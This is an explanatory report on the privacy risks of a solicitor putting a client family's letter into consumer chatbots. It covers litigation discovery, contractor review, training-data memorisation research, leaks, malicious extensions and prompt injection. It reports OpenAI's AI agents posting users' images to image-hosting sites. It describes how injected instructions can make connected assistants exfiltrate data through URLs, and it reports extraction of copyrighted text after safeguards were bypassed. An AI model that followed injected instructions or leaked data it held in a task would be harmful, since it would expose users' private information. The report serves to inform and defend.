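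On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two further collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows the litigation, quotes the order, which told the two sides to agree on how to de-identify the chats and protect users' privacy. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), all 88 million dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles. The publishers say that OpenAI had assembled the larger collection for its own tests by June 2023 and had already removed identifying details from it. If that is right, OpenAI kept users' chats in a research dataset separate from their chat histories, and few users would have had reason to suspect it.

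In their July 2026 motion, the publishers also allege that OpenAI let more than a million of the chats selected for the original sample be deleted and substituted others, and that it replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports the wider accusation that the company is hiding important evidence. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). In its timeline of the lawsuit, which runs to the end of October 2026, OpenAI says it has complied with the order on the 20 million chats. The timeline lists no ruling on the motion.

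### Reviewers and contractors

People at the provider probably never read most conversations. Software may flag a chat for a safety check, or the company may pick it for quality control, in which people read ordinary chats and grade the answers to help improve its models. A routine letter about a child's schooling is unlikely to trigger a safety flag, but the company could pick it for quality control as easily as any other chat.

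In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read and grade ordinary chats, under the name Project Lily. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, writes that usernames are hidden, but that a summary of the user's memories can appear above the prompt. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and roughly where they live. This makes the memory feature more of a risk to clients, because a detail saved from the family's letter could in principle appear above an unrelated request that a contractor is grading.

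OpenAI says that a program called Privacy Filter removes personal information before the contractors see a chat, but acknowledges that the program can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when context is limited. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) also reports OpenAI's admission that some sensitive information may remain visible. Client letters seem hard to filter because they are full of case references, unusual family circumstances and the names of small organisations.

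404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats. OpenAI pointed to a help page, but only after publication. More than a year earlier, King and colleagues had found that OpenAI disclosed human review for training in its documents and advised users to leave out anything they would not want a reviewer to see. The information was public, but users had to know where to look. Constantin argues that European law required OpenAI to inform people at the time it collected the chats, whether or not a contractor could identify anyone.

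Other providers also have people review chats. Anthropic confirmed that it does this for users who have the relevant setting switched on, and said that it removes account identifiers first. Google warns Gemini users not to enter confidential information because reviewers may see it. Contract workers for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifiable information in users' chats, and the reporters identified at least one person from material the workers shared. The Meta case is the best evidence that hiding the account name is not enough to keep users anonymous, but it involves only one company, and a filter as thorough as OpenAI's is supposed to be might have prevented it.

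Two ChatGPT users have since filed a proposed class action, a suit on behalf of everyone in the same position. They allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, and that staff at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI has publicly responded to the reporting by pointing to its filter and its help page.

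In November 2025, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the company was developing encryption on the user's device, which would make messages unreadable even to OpenAI. Automated systems would look for abuse, and only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small, vetted team. If OpenAI builds this for ordinary chats, contractors probably could not keep grading them without the user's agreement. Ten months after Stuckey's statement, contractors were still reading chats as before.

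### Advertising companies

Many websites contain tracking code from Meta or Google, which reports what visitors do so that advertisers can measure and target their ads. On a chatbot's site, this code could reveal what somebody asked.

A ChatGPT user has sued OpenAI in federal court in California, alleging that it wrongly disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. OpenAI asked the judge in August 2026 to dismiss the case. It argues that she agreed to terms that "expressly inform users" that it may disclose information about their use of ChatGPT, including their prompts, to third parties (quoted in MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026).

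That defence does not concede that OpenAI sent anyone's queries to an advertising company, and it may well succeed against a user who accepted the terms. But it is uncomfortable for professionals however the judge rules, because OpenAI argues that the kind of terms the solicitor accepted allow it to disclose prompts, and the family never accepted any terms. A solicitor who told the family that the letter had stayed between the firm and a chatbot would be giving an assurance that OpenAI, on its own argument, has not given.

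### Police and litigants

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a July 2025 podcast interview that if someone told ChatGPT their most sensitive secrets and a lawsuit followed, "we could be required to produce that". *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT* (Smith, 2025) reports that he called this "very screwed up". Most providers' privacy policies allow such disclosure. As Bloomberg Law notes, they warn users that the company may share personal information to comply with legal obligations, and even the European Union's data protection law leaves room for such demands. The policies' wording covers a police force with a valid warrant as well as a publisher with a court order.

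The publishers asked for an enormous sample of chats and had no interest in who the users were, so de-identification did little to hinder them. A police officer, or the other parent in a custody dispute, would probably want one person's chats with the names left in. De-identification could not protect the family in that case, and any protection would have to come from privilege or from limits on what a court will order.

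Anthropic, like OpenAI, has handed over chats in bulk. OpenAI says that Anthropic had agreed to produce five million of its users' conversations in another case, and that both Wang and the Times relied on that example. Sag "absolutely" expects similar demands in other lawsuits about what chatbots have written, including those alleging that chatbots harmed users' mental health.

Retention matters more here than a provider's promise to resist demands for data, because a provider can hand over only what it still has. OpenAI fought the publishers' demand before two judges for months and lost. Only customers whose prompts OpenAI had not stored faced no risk to their text.

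## Whether a model can repeat what it was trained on

If a provider trains on chats, some trace of the letter may remain in a model that hundreds of millions of people use. The judiciary warns that a public chatbot can draw on one person's question when answering another, which assumes that the model could reproduce this trace. Researchers have tested when models repeat their training data, and repetition of a single letter looks very unlikely. They know less about the later stages of training, when providers probably use many of the chats they collect.

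### How a chat becomes training data

The provider first leaves out the chats it has promised not to use. OpenAI applies an opt-out only to new conversations, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, so opting out may come too late for letters the solicitor has already pasted in. Anthropic leaves deleted conversations out of future training, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025).

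The provider then removes some identifying details. OpenAI (2025) describes separating chats from user accounts and filtering out identifying information. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* similarly describes unlinking each chat from the user's email address and using tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. Unlinking doesn't remove the family's details from the chat itself, so their privacy depends on the filter.

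OpenAI has released a version of Privacy Filter, the program it runs on chats before contractors read them. This version looks for eight kinds of information: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. On a standard benchmark, it caught 98% of the personal details. None of the categories covers a diagnosis. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version internally, which may look for more. It recommends human review for legal and medical text. The filter would probably remove the child's name and address from the solicitor's letter but could well leave the medical history.

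Developers first pre-train the model on an enormous body of text, mostly from public sources, to give it a general command of language. They then fine-tune it on much smaller collections of examples and human feedback, often going over the same examples several times. OpenAI's fine-tuning includes feedback from users who allow it. Neither company's account gives the number of times training repeats a chat, and that number matters a great deal.

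### How a model stores a passage

During training, the model predicts each token of a text. Software compares each prediction with the real token and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the real token more likely next time. Each adjustment changes very little, but many in the same direction can make a passage so likely that the model produces it word for word.

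Researchers call a passage from the training data "extractably memorised" if someone without access to that data can construct a prompt that makes the model output it. *Retracing the Past* (2025) adopts this definition from Nasr and colleagues. In the usual laboratory test, extraction is easier because researchers already have the training text. They give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly, as *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes.

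Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how much difference a single training document makes. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and forum posts, and randomly chose one from each pair to insert into the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. They then compared the resulting model with the developer's version, which had the same training without the insertions.

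Banaei and colleagues found that one exposure to a new document raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average, which makes the exact wording of a 50-token passage about three times likelier. The logarithm of the probability rose almost in proportion to the number of copies, so the probability itself grew roughly exponentially. Based on the averages they report, eight copies of a paper would make a 50-token passage roughly 3,000 times likelier, and 32 copies would make it nearly six quadrillion times likelier.

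The size of the training data also matters. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with one billion and eight billion parameters on data into which they had inserted biographies, court cases and other texts up to 256 times each. The risk depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the training data, so a password that appeared once was memorized more strongly in a smaller collection. Memorization could also fade if the text did not appear again.

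Larger models generally reproduce more of their training data, as *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. This is probably because they have more parameters in which to fit unusual details. A longer prompt also makes reproduction more likely because it rules out other continuations. When Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested models trained on hospital records in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, extraction succeeded much more often as the prompt grew from 25 to 50 tokens, but only slightly more often after that. The number of times a name appeared in the training data was a poor predictor of whether it came out, explaining less than 24% of the variation.

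### What researchers have extracted

In 2021 researchers extracted hundreds of exact passages of training text from GPT-2, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) notes that these included people's names and addresses. In 2023 other researchers extracted training text from ChatGPT itself. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that 5,000 prompts to GPT-J, an older open model, produced 374 different email addresses from the Enron emails, a public collection in the model's training data. None of the prompts named anybody.

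Commercial chatbots can still reproduce long texts. Ahmed and colleagues tested four of them in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced 76.8% and 70.3% without any bypass, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4%. Providers have since released newer models, but the experiment shows that safeguards don't always prevent extraction. Most attempts recovered no more than 10% of a book, even though the researchers chose books they had reason to think the models had memorised. The Harry Potter results may not apply to the solicitor's letter, which isn't copied and quoted all over the internet as Harry Potter is.

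A model can also match its training text by guessing. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues gave a larger OLMo model the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and of 5,000 written later, which it could not have memorised. It completed the next ten tokens correctly for 7.54% of the first group and 1.84% of the second, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction could have been guesswork. With 50 tokens to complete, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%.

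Guesswork matters even more when models appear to recall personal data. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three multilingual models on email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. The largest model completed 1.08% of the email addresses when given the text that came before them. Most of those successes came when the prompt already contained much of the answer, such as the person's name, or a fax number one digit away from the phone number. Without these cases, the success rate fell to nearly zero. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, so larger ones might reveal more personal data.

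### Testing whether a document was in the training data

Suppose the family obtains the letter and wants to know whether a provider trained a model on it. The technique for this is membership inference, which looks for signs that the model predicts the text better than it would have without training on it.

Researchers often score a test for detecting training documents by the chance that it ranks a random training document above a random unseen one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Banaei and colleagues reached 0.767 for documents inserted once into the training data, but only by comparing the model with a near-identical one trained without them, which no outsider would have. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unseen documents, their main test caught 3.8% of the training documents. At those rates, if one document in 500 came from the training data, more than 99% of flagged documents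 would be false alarms. Without a comparison model, none of the methods scored above 0.57.

Other recent studies had similar results. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) found that a method that needs much more computation could work on pre-trained models, but it scored below 0.7 in practical settings. Luo and colleagues' results were close to random for text containing email addresses.

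Large sets of documents are much easier to detect than single documents. With a close comparison model, Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that a model had been trained on the set. Dozens of letters pasted in by a firm might therefore be detectable when a single letter would not be. Short, formulaic forum posts were also easier to identify than scientific papers, and many professional letters are short and formulaic.

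### Fine-tuning on small collections

The reassuring results come mostly from pre-training or similar stages. Fine-tuning can make a model memorise more because the datasets are smaller and the model trains on them repeatedly. Mireshghallah and Li cite a study in which fine-tuning raised memorisation from 0–5% to 60–75%.

*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) comes closest to the solicitor's situation. Furukawa and Oprea added invented personal details to medical and legal conversations, fine-tuned models on them, and tried to recover a named person's email address, city or date of birth. Knowing a little about the person's symptoms or legal dispute could substantially improve the results. That is worrying in a family case because the person with most reason to look may be the other parent,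 who already knows a lot. However, the method needs the model's probabilities for each token, and a consumer chatbot normally shows only text.

*Orchestration-Free Customer Service Automation* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on 1,000 customer dialogues often reproduced the customers' preferences. But the test supplied a list of possible answers, which made success much easier than it would be for a stranger without such a list.

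Szep and colleagues fine-tuned models on 26,306 real discharge summaries from a Munich hospital, going over the data at least ten times. Given the exact text before a name, their smallest Llama model completed one name correctly before fine-tuning and one afterwards. When the researchers also supplied the first letter, correct completions rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 afterwards, but those 91 covered only 15 different names. When they counted any output that matched a name somewhere in the records, the model produced 719 different names even before fine-tuning, presumably because many were common. So the model did retain some information from the records, but the larger counts overstate how much a stranger could learn about a patient.

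### The chance that a stranger retrieves the letter

For the child's diagnosis to reach a stranger through a model, the provider has to select the chat for training, the filter has to miss enough detail to identify the family, and the model has to memorise the passage. The stranger then has to find a prompt that makes the model reproduce the passage, and has to recognise it as true, even though chatbots often write realistic letters about imaginary families.

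A rough calculation shows that a model is very unlikely to reproduce a passage exactly after one exposure. If it has probability *p* of producing the passage on each attempt, the chance of getting it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books published after its training and found that even the most likely 50-token passage of new prose had a probability of about 10⁻²¹ or less. In OLMo, a much smaller model, one exposure tripled the probability on average. If it did the same here, a stranger making a thousand attempts a second would need more than twice the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of retrieving the passage.

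The real risk is higher than this because larger models memorise more, a diagnosis is only a few tokens long, and a stranger would need only a paraphrase. The letter may also appear more than once, since a solicitor who asks for five redrafts creates a chat with six versions, each containing the same facts. Banaei and colleagues could detect most of the papers they inserted only after the model had seen them between four and eight times. However, they spread those copies through the training, so repetition inside one chat may have a different effect. Detecting a text is also much easier than extracting it.

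None of these reasons makes retrieval likely. A stranger who tries to find this family's letter will almost certainly fail, and one who isn't looking for it is even less likely to come across it. The risk is higher for a firm that pastes the same case summary into dozens of chats, particularly if the provider fine-tunes on those chats.

### Whether it has ever happened

Nobody appears to have documented a case in which a professional entered client data into a consumer chatbot, the data was used for training, and the chatbot later repeated it to a stranger. Mireshghallah and Li cite experiments on this risk, whereas they name actual breaches of stored chats.

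That is only weak evidence of safety, because hardly anyone is in a position to notice a leak. The client usually doesn't know about the upload, the stranger who receives the text has no reason to think it describes a real child, and the solicitor never sees the stranger's screen. Outsiders can't search the training data to check a suspicion, and membership inference is too unreliable to show whether it contains a particular letter. Failed attempts at extraction don't rule out memorisation either, because, as Cooper and colleagues point out, a model may have memorised text that a particular method fails to extract. They found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but estimated that 100,000 attempts per passage would recover only 12.3% of the book word for word.

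### Whether memorisation gets too much attention

In their position paper *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers have concentrated on models repeating their training data while more pressing threats have gone without good answers. They call exact repetition of pre-training data an "overrated" danger, especially for text that appears fewer than four times in that data.

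One study used GPT-4.1 to classify 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. In that classification, 48.4% of the papers dealt with leakage of training data, 43.6% with direct leakage of chats, 5.8% with inferring personal attributes, 2.0% with leaks through AI agents and connected documents, and 0.2% with gathering scattered facts about a person.

Leakage of stored chats received nearly as much attention as memorisation, so the count doesn't quite show that memorisation has displaced research on the risks most relevant to the solicitor. Mireshghallah and Li reply that the work on leakage is mostly about encryption and decentralised computing, with little on consent or court orders. That criticism is fair, but technical conferences are an unlikely place to find research on court orders, which lawyers publish elsewhere. The count also has few chat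 studies to draw on for much of the decade it covers, because far fewer chats existed before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

Their ranking of the risks is better supported. Later experiments support them on text that appears once in pre-training, and a stored chat contains the whole letter in readable form, so nobody needs to extract it from a model. They also accept that fine-tuning on user data is a real danger. A professional should worry about the stored copy first, without assuming that the model is harmless.

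### Why deletion does not reach a trained model

Deleting a chat before the provider assembles its training data can keep the letter out of the model. Once the model has been trained on the letter, there is no passage in it to find and erase, because training made tiny changes to a vast number of parameters that other documents also changed.

Anthropic says that models "do not store text like a database", and that it does not link personal data gathered incidentally for training to specific people, which limits what it can find when someone asks for erasure. It will consider complaints about personal data in Claude's answers, and OpenAI lets people ask it to remove personal data from its models' outputs. Blocking an answer this way may protect the family in practice, but the trace of their data stays in the model.

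The comparison with a database is fair for most training text but misleading for a book that a model can reproduce almost in full. A German court has held that text memorised in a model can itself be an infringing copy, according to Ahmed and colleagues, though the ruling was under appeal when they wrote.

The only sure remedy is to retrain without the letter, which is very expensive for a large model. "Machine unlearning" methods try to suppress particular information through further training. Szep and colleagues found that one such method reduced leakage fairly consistently, but it needs examples of what to suppress, so someone would have to give the provider the family's details again. They also tested differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one example and adds random noise during training. In one test on the hospital records, it cut leakage by more than 60% but made training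 unstable. A provider also has to use it while training the model and can't apply it afterwards.

Regulators can order a company to destroy a model. King and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission had made three companies delete both the personal data they had misused and the algorithms they had trained on it. As of 2025, it had not done this to a developer of large language models.

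## How stored conversations leak or are stolen

A family's letter stored in a solicitor's chat history can be exposed in at least six ways. The user may publish it by mistake, the provider or a supplier may expose it by mistake, a lesser-known app may leave its storage unsecured, a thief may get into the account, a browser extension may copy the text, or hidden instructions may make a connected assistant send it out. In some known cases strangers obtained the text, while in others researchers found an unsecured database and nobody knows whether anyone else had accessed it.

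### Links that users share

When a user shares a chat, the service puts it on a web page that anyone with the address can open. If the solicitor sent a colleague such a link to share the shortened letter, the colleague would also see the original letter above it.

In 2025, ChatGPT also let users make a shared page discoverable by search engines. Users had to pick a chat and then tick a box, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote in a post quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Flips Switch After Google Indexes Private Chats In Search*. A disclaimer warned them that the chat could appear in search results. Fortune (2025) reported that Google still indexed more than 4,500 shared conversations, some of them highly personal. OpenAI had removed the option by 5 August (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*).

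Unclear wording, as well as carelessness, may have led people to expose conversations through ChatGPT's share feature. *Safeguarding your business in the wake of the ChatGPT share breach*, a briefing by the law firm Harbottle & Lewis, notes that the wording differed between the web, iPhone and Android versions, which left people unsure whether a shared chat was private. It also reports researchers' allegation that someone had archived over 100,000 conversations, some of which stayed accessible after OpenAI asked search engines to remove the links. If that is right, withdrawing the feature did little for people whose conversations had already been archived.

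Other companies have had the same problem. Shared chats from Grok, xAI's chatbot, appeared in Google search results later that August. In July 2026, Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) reported that business plans and documents about running a clinical trial were among the files that Claude users had made and shared. Anthropic said that it does not give search engines a list of these links, and that a search engine can find one only after someone posts it somewhere the engine can reach, such as a forum. If that is right, emailing the link to one colleague would not put the letter on Google, but the firm would be relying on everyone who later received the link not to post it.

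### Links that tracking code collects

A chat has a web address even if the user never shares it, and tracking code on the page may pass that address to other companies. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) tested 20 chatbots and found analytics services on 17 and advertising services on 12. Gemini and Meta AI contacted no outside company, but Google and Meta run their own advertising businesses. According to MediaPost, 15 of the 20 chatbots sent the conversation's address to at least one outside company. Three smaller services, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, transmitted the conversations themselves in plain text.

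In LeakyLM, researchers at the IMDEA Networks Institute looked more closely at four chatbots (IMDEA Networks, *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think*, 2026). They found that when a user was logged in to a free account, ChatGPT sent Google Analytics the web address and title of each chat, regardless of the user's cookie choices. Claude sent Intercom, a customer-support supplier, the user's email address and the web address of the open chat about every two minutes.

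Only the owner can open an unshared ChatGPT or Claude chat, so a tracking company can't read one just by having its address. Grok's chats were open by default to anyone with the address, so a company that received it could read the chat. The researchers had no evidence that any tracking company had done so.

*LeakyLM*, a reply to the IMDEA work by the blogger ndurner, argues that the IMDEA framing is more dramatic than the evidence, because ChatGPT and Claude were passing on links, titles and identifiers but no conversations. The correction is fair, but it matters less to a solicitor than to most users. ChatGPT writes titles from what the user has typed, and a title that mentions a child's surname and a custody dispute reveals confidential information.

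### Failures at the provider and its suppliers

OpenAI's best-known leak came from an ordinary software bug. ChatGPT kept user information in a cache and reused a pool of connections to fetch it. If the system cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the response stayed in the connection, and the next request on that connection could receive another user's data. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March 2023, OpenAI made a server change that caused many more cancellations.

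A bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's chats, according to OpenAI's notice. They may also have seen the first message of a new conversation if both people were active at about the same time. A solicitor who wants a letter shortened will usually paste it into the first message, so the bug could have exposed client letters. It may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the bug and contacted the affected subscribers.

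Chatbot companies' suppliers can also be breached, but they may hold much less data. On 9 November 2025, the analytics company Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had copied some of its data. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists names, email addresses and approximate locations among the stolen details, and says no chats or passwords were involved. Most of those affected used OpenAI's developer platform. In December, OpenAI clarified that the breach also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, including people who had written to its help centre. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned users to expect convincing fake emails, which are a common first step towards stealing an account.

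In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that the Chinese provider DeepSeek had left a database containing chat histories on the open internet without a password. Wiz found it "within minutes" of starting to look, Fortune (2025) reported.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a new kind of leak, in which AI agents running inside its training and testing systems took images that users had put into ChatGPT and posted them on image-hosting sites. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reports 53 such instances. The agents posted the images as unlisted links, and OpenAI had got most, but not all, of them removed. Every image came from a user who had not opted out of training. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data unless an administrator opts in.

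The images were part of OpenAI's training data, which is why the agents had them. Three people familiar with the company's practices said such data may still contain identifying details and could leak while a model works (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026, *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*). OpenAI would not say whether the images identified real people.

Fifty-three is a tiny number for a service of ChatGPT's size, although OpenAI expected its review to take months more. The case still changes the argument about training, because these agents had direct access to the training material, so data could be exposed without a model memorising it. If a solicitor had photographed the letter and uploaded the picture with the training setting left on, it would have gone into the same pool those images came from.

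### Small apps and resellers

Many people use ChatGPT or Claude through a third-party app, often because it is cheaper or offers several models in one place. The app's maker then keeps its own copy of the chats, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's security does not protect.

In October 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews reported that 302.ai, a reseller of this kind, had left 17.6 million files (22.72 terabytes) in a publicly accessible storage area on Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026), most of the data was images, video and audio. The more than 144,000 chat logs made up under 1% of the files, but some contained dates of birth, contact details and home addresses. About 26,000 other files, which were compressed, held summaries of conversations and the documents that users had attached. The data went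 offline after the researchers contacted the company, and they found no evidence that criminals had downloaded anything.

Several logs came from a sex doll manufacturer's customer-support chatbot. Much like the solicitor's client, the customers had written to a business about something private, and the business had passed their messages to a company they had probably never heard of.

Chat & Ask AI, a phone app that connects to other companies' models, exposed far more conversations through a badly configured database on Google's Firebase platform. An independent researcher who goes by Harry told 404 Media that he could read 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, and he copied a million of them to analyse. He then scanned 200 iPhone apps and found the same flaw in 103, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*. This suggests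 that the mistake is common, although his sample may not be representative of all apps. The developer reportedly fixed its apps within hours of hearing from him on 20 January 2026, but the database may have been open for a long time before that.

Apps built for businesses have the same weakness. WotNot, an Indian start-up that helps companies build chatbots, left 346,381 files, including medical records and passport scans, open to anyone on the internet (Cluley, 2024, *AI chatbot startup WotNot leaks 346,000 files, including passports and medical records*).

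### Stolen accounts

A thief can read a solicitor's stored conversations by signing in as the solicitor, without breaking into OpenAI. If the solicitor reuses passwords, one leaked from another website may work. Malware can also copy the passwords saved in a browser, along with session tokens, the small pieces of data that keep a user signed in. With a session token, a thief may be able to skip the password and any second check. In June 2023 the security company Group-IB reported that criminals were trading data from more than 100,000 infected devices with saved ChatGPT logins.

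Tokens can also leak from the service. Vyro AI, a maker of chatbot and image apps, left a server unprotected, exposing logs that contained users' access tokens. Attackers could have used these to take over accounts at scale and read chat histories, according to *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server* in Today's General Counsel, though this is not evidence that they did.

The damage depends on what the owner has left in the chat history. A solicitor who pastes in three letters a week and deletes nothing will have about 300 letters there after two years, sorted by date and searchable by name. Deleting old chats protects against this kind of theft, even though the provider keeps its own copy for a while. So does a second check at sign-in, which OpenAI recommends to all users. On a personal account, the solicitor has to remember to do both.

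### Browser extensions

Chatbots encrypt messages on their way to the provider, but the browser has to show them in plain text, so an extension with permission to read the page can read the chat.

The security company Koi found that Urban VPN Proxy, a free Chrome extension with more than six million users, was collecting users' conversations on ten AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. Whenever a user opened one of them, the extension inserted a script that intercepted traffic between the page and the provider. It sent every prompt and answer to the extension company's servers, even when the user had switched the VPN off. Seven other listings from the same publisher in the Chrome and Edge stores, including an ad blocker, contained the same code. Together, the listings had over eight million users.

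The publisher added the copying code in an update on 9 July 2025. Browsers install such updates automatically, so existing users got it without doing anything. The publisher is affiliated with a data broker, BiScience. The publisher's privacy policy says "We also disclose the AI prompts for marketing analytics purposes." The installation screen presented the monitoring as protection for users.

Koi sells software that detects such extensions, so it has a commercial interest in raising alarm about them, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Urban VPN Proxy Accused of Harvesting AI Chat Conversations* treats the findings as allegations. But Koi's account of the code is specific enough for others to check, and the publisher acknowledges in its own policy that it collects prompts and answers. Nothing the solicitor does inside ChatGPT would help, because temporary chats, training opt-outs and deletions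 apply only to the provider's copy, and the data broker already has another. A business account would not help either if the solicitor opened it in the same browser.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of any fetched document or web page as one long sequence of tokens. Developers train models to follow the user and to treat fetched text as material to work on. But the model has no separate channel for commands, so it sometimes follows an instruction that a stranger has written into a document.

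In a chat with no outside connections, malicious text may do no worse than produce a misleading summary. Serious harm requires an assistant that reads text from strangers, has access to private information and can send data out. This can be hard to spot because a web address can itself carry information. An assistant that opens an address, or loads a picture from one, may deliver data to whoever runs the site.

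Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes a leak through web addresses that the blog's researcher reported to OpenAI in early 2023. It worked without the user clicking on anything. He also told Microsoft, whose Bing Chat had the same problem, and Microsoft restricted image loading in May 2023. He found that OpenAI had little interest in fixing the leak. Nearly three years later, he welcomed an OpenAI paper about new defences against such leaks.

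Linking a chatbot to other accounts creates more risk here than the chat history does. If the solicitor connects a personal chatbot account to a work mailbox and asks for a summary of the morning's email, the account exposes every client who has ever emailed, not just what the solicitor has pasted into it. In a contested case, the other side also has a legitimate reason to send the solicitor documents, and perhaps a motive to see the replies. An agent that can browse, fill in forms and send messages can leak data in still more ways. Researchers have demonstrated similar attacks on assistants sold to businesses.

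An agent can also leak data without an attacker, as OpenAI's own agents did with the users' images. Conrad Stosz of the research group Transluce told Mills it was "certainly plausible" for an agent with sensitive information to reveal some of it while carrying out an ordinary instruction.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

Someone on the same network, such as the operator of a hotel's wifi, can't read an encrypted chat but can see the size and timing of the packets that carry it. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model produces them, and the size and timing of those pieces vary with the subject. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), researchers at Microsoft trained software to pick out conversations on one chosen topic from these patterns alone, and it did so with high accuracy for most of the 28 models they tested.

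An eavesdropper might learn from this that the solicitor had asked about a particular subject, but would not learn the child's name or the wording of the letter. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI have since added defences. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each piece of an answer so that its size reveals less. For most professionals, this kind of eavesdropping is the smallest of the risks discussed here.

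### Which routes matter most

The ratings in this table are rough because the published figures don't establish how often each kind of leak happens. Some figures count chats, others users or files, and many describe what a stranger could have taken. They also come largely from companies that look for leaks, so a quiet theft from one account will rarely appear in them.

| Route | How common | What gets out | What a personal account makes worse |
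|---|---|---|---|
| Shared link | Common, at several providers | One chat per link | Nobody at the firm can find the link or withdraw it |
| Large provider or its supplier | Uncommon, going by disclosed cases | Often titles, contact details or single items | The provider tells the user, and the firm may never hear |
| Small app or reseller | Common | Whole histories, with attachments | Nobody at the firm has checked the app |
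| Stolen account | Probably common | The whole history | Nobody at the firm can require a second check or end the thief's session |
| Browser extension | Millions of users in one case | Every chat while the extension is installed | The solicitor may use a home computer that the firm doesn't manage |
| Prompt injection | Unknown, since victims may not notice | Anything the assistant can reach | Nobody at the firm limits what the solicitor connects |

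For a solicitor who uses a large provider and never shares links, the greatest dangers look like a stolen account and a malicious browser extension. Either can expose years of work even if the provider makes no mistake. For anyone who connects a mailbox to the chatbot, prompt injection could become a greater danger than both. Known faults at large providers have mostly exposed fragments of data, though they get far more publicity.

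Nearly every kind of leak or theft is worse when client data is in a personal account, because the firm has no administrator for that account. After the Mixpanel breach, OpenAI notified organisations and their administrators as well as individual users. With a personal account, the firm learns of a breach only if the solicitor reports it, and the solicitor may be reluctant to admit to having pasted in client letters. The firm also can't close the account when the solicitor leaves for another job, so the solicitor takes the clients' letters along.

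### The comparison with email and cloud storage

Other cloud services leak in the same ways as chatbots. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft's AI researchers had exposed 38 terabytes of data, including over 30,000 internal Teams messages, through a sharing link on Azure. Microsoft said that no customer data was involved. The 302.ai and WotNot leaks were failures of ordinary cloud storage that happened to contain chats. Thieves also steal email passwords, and an extension that can intercept a chatbot's traffic could also intercept webmail.

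The reply is right that chatbots are not unusually prone to leaks, except through prompt injection. A chatbot may follow the instructions in a malicious message, whereas an ordinary mailbox only stores it.

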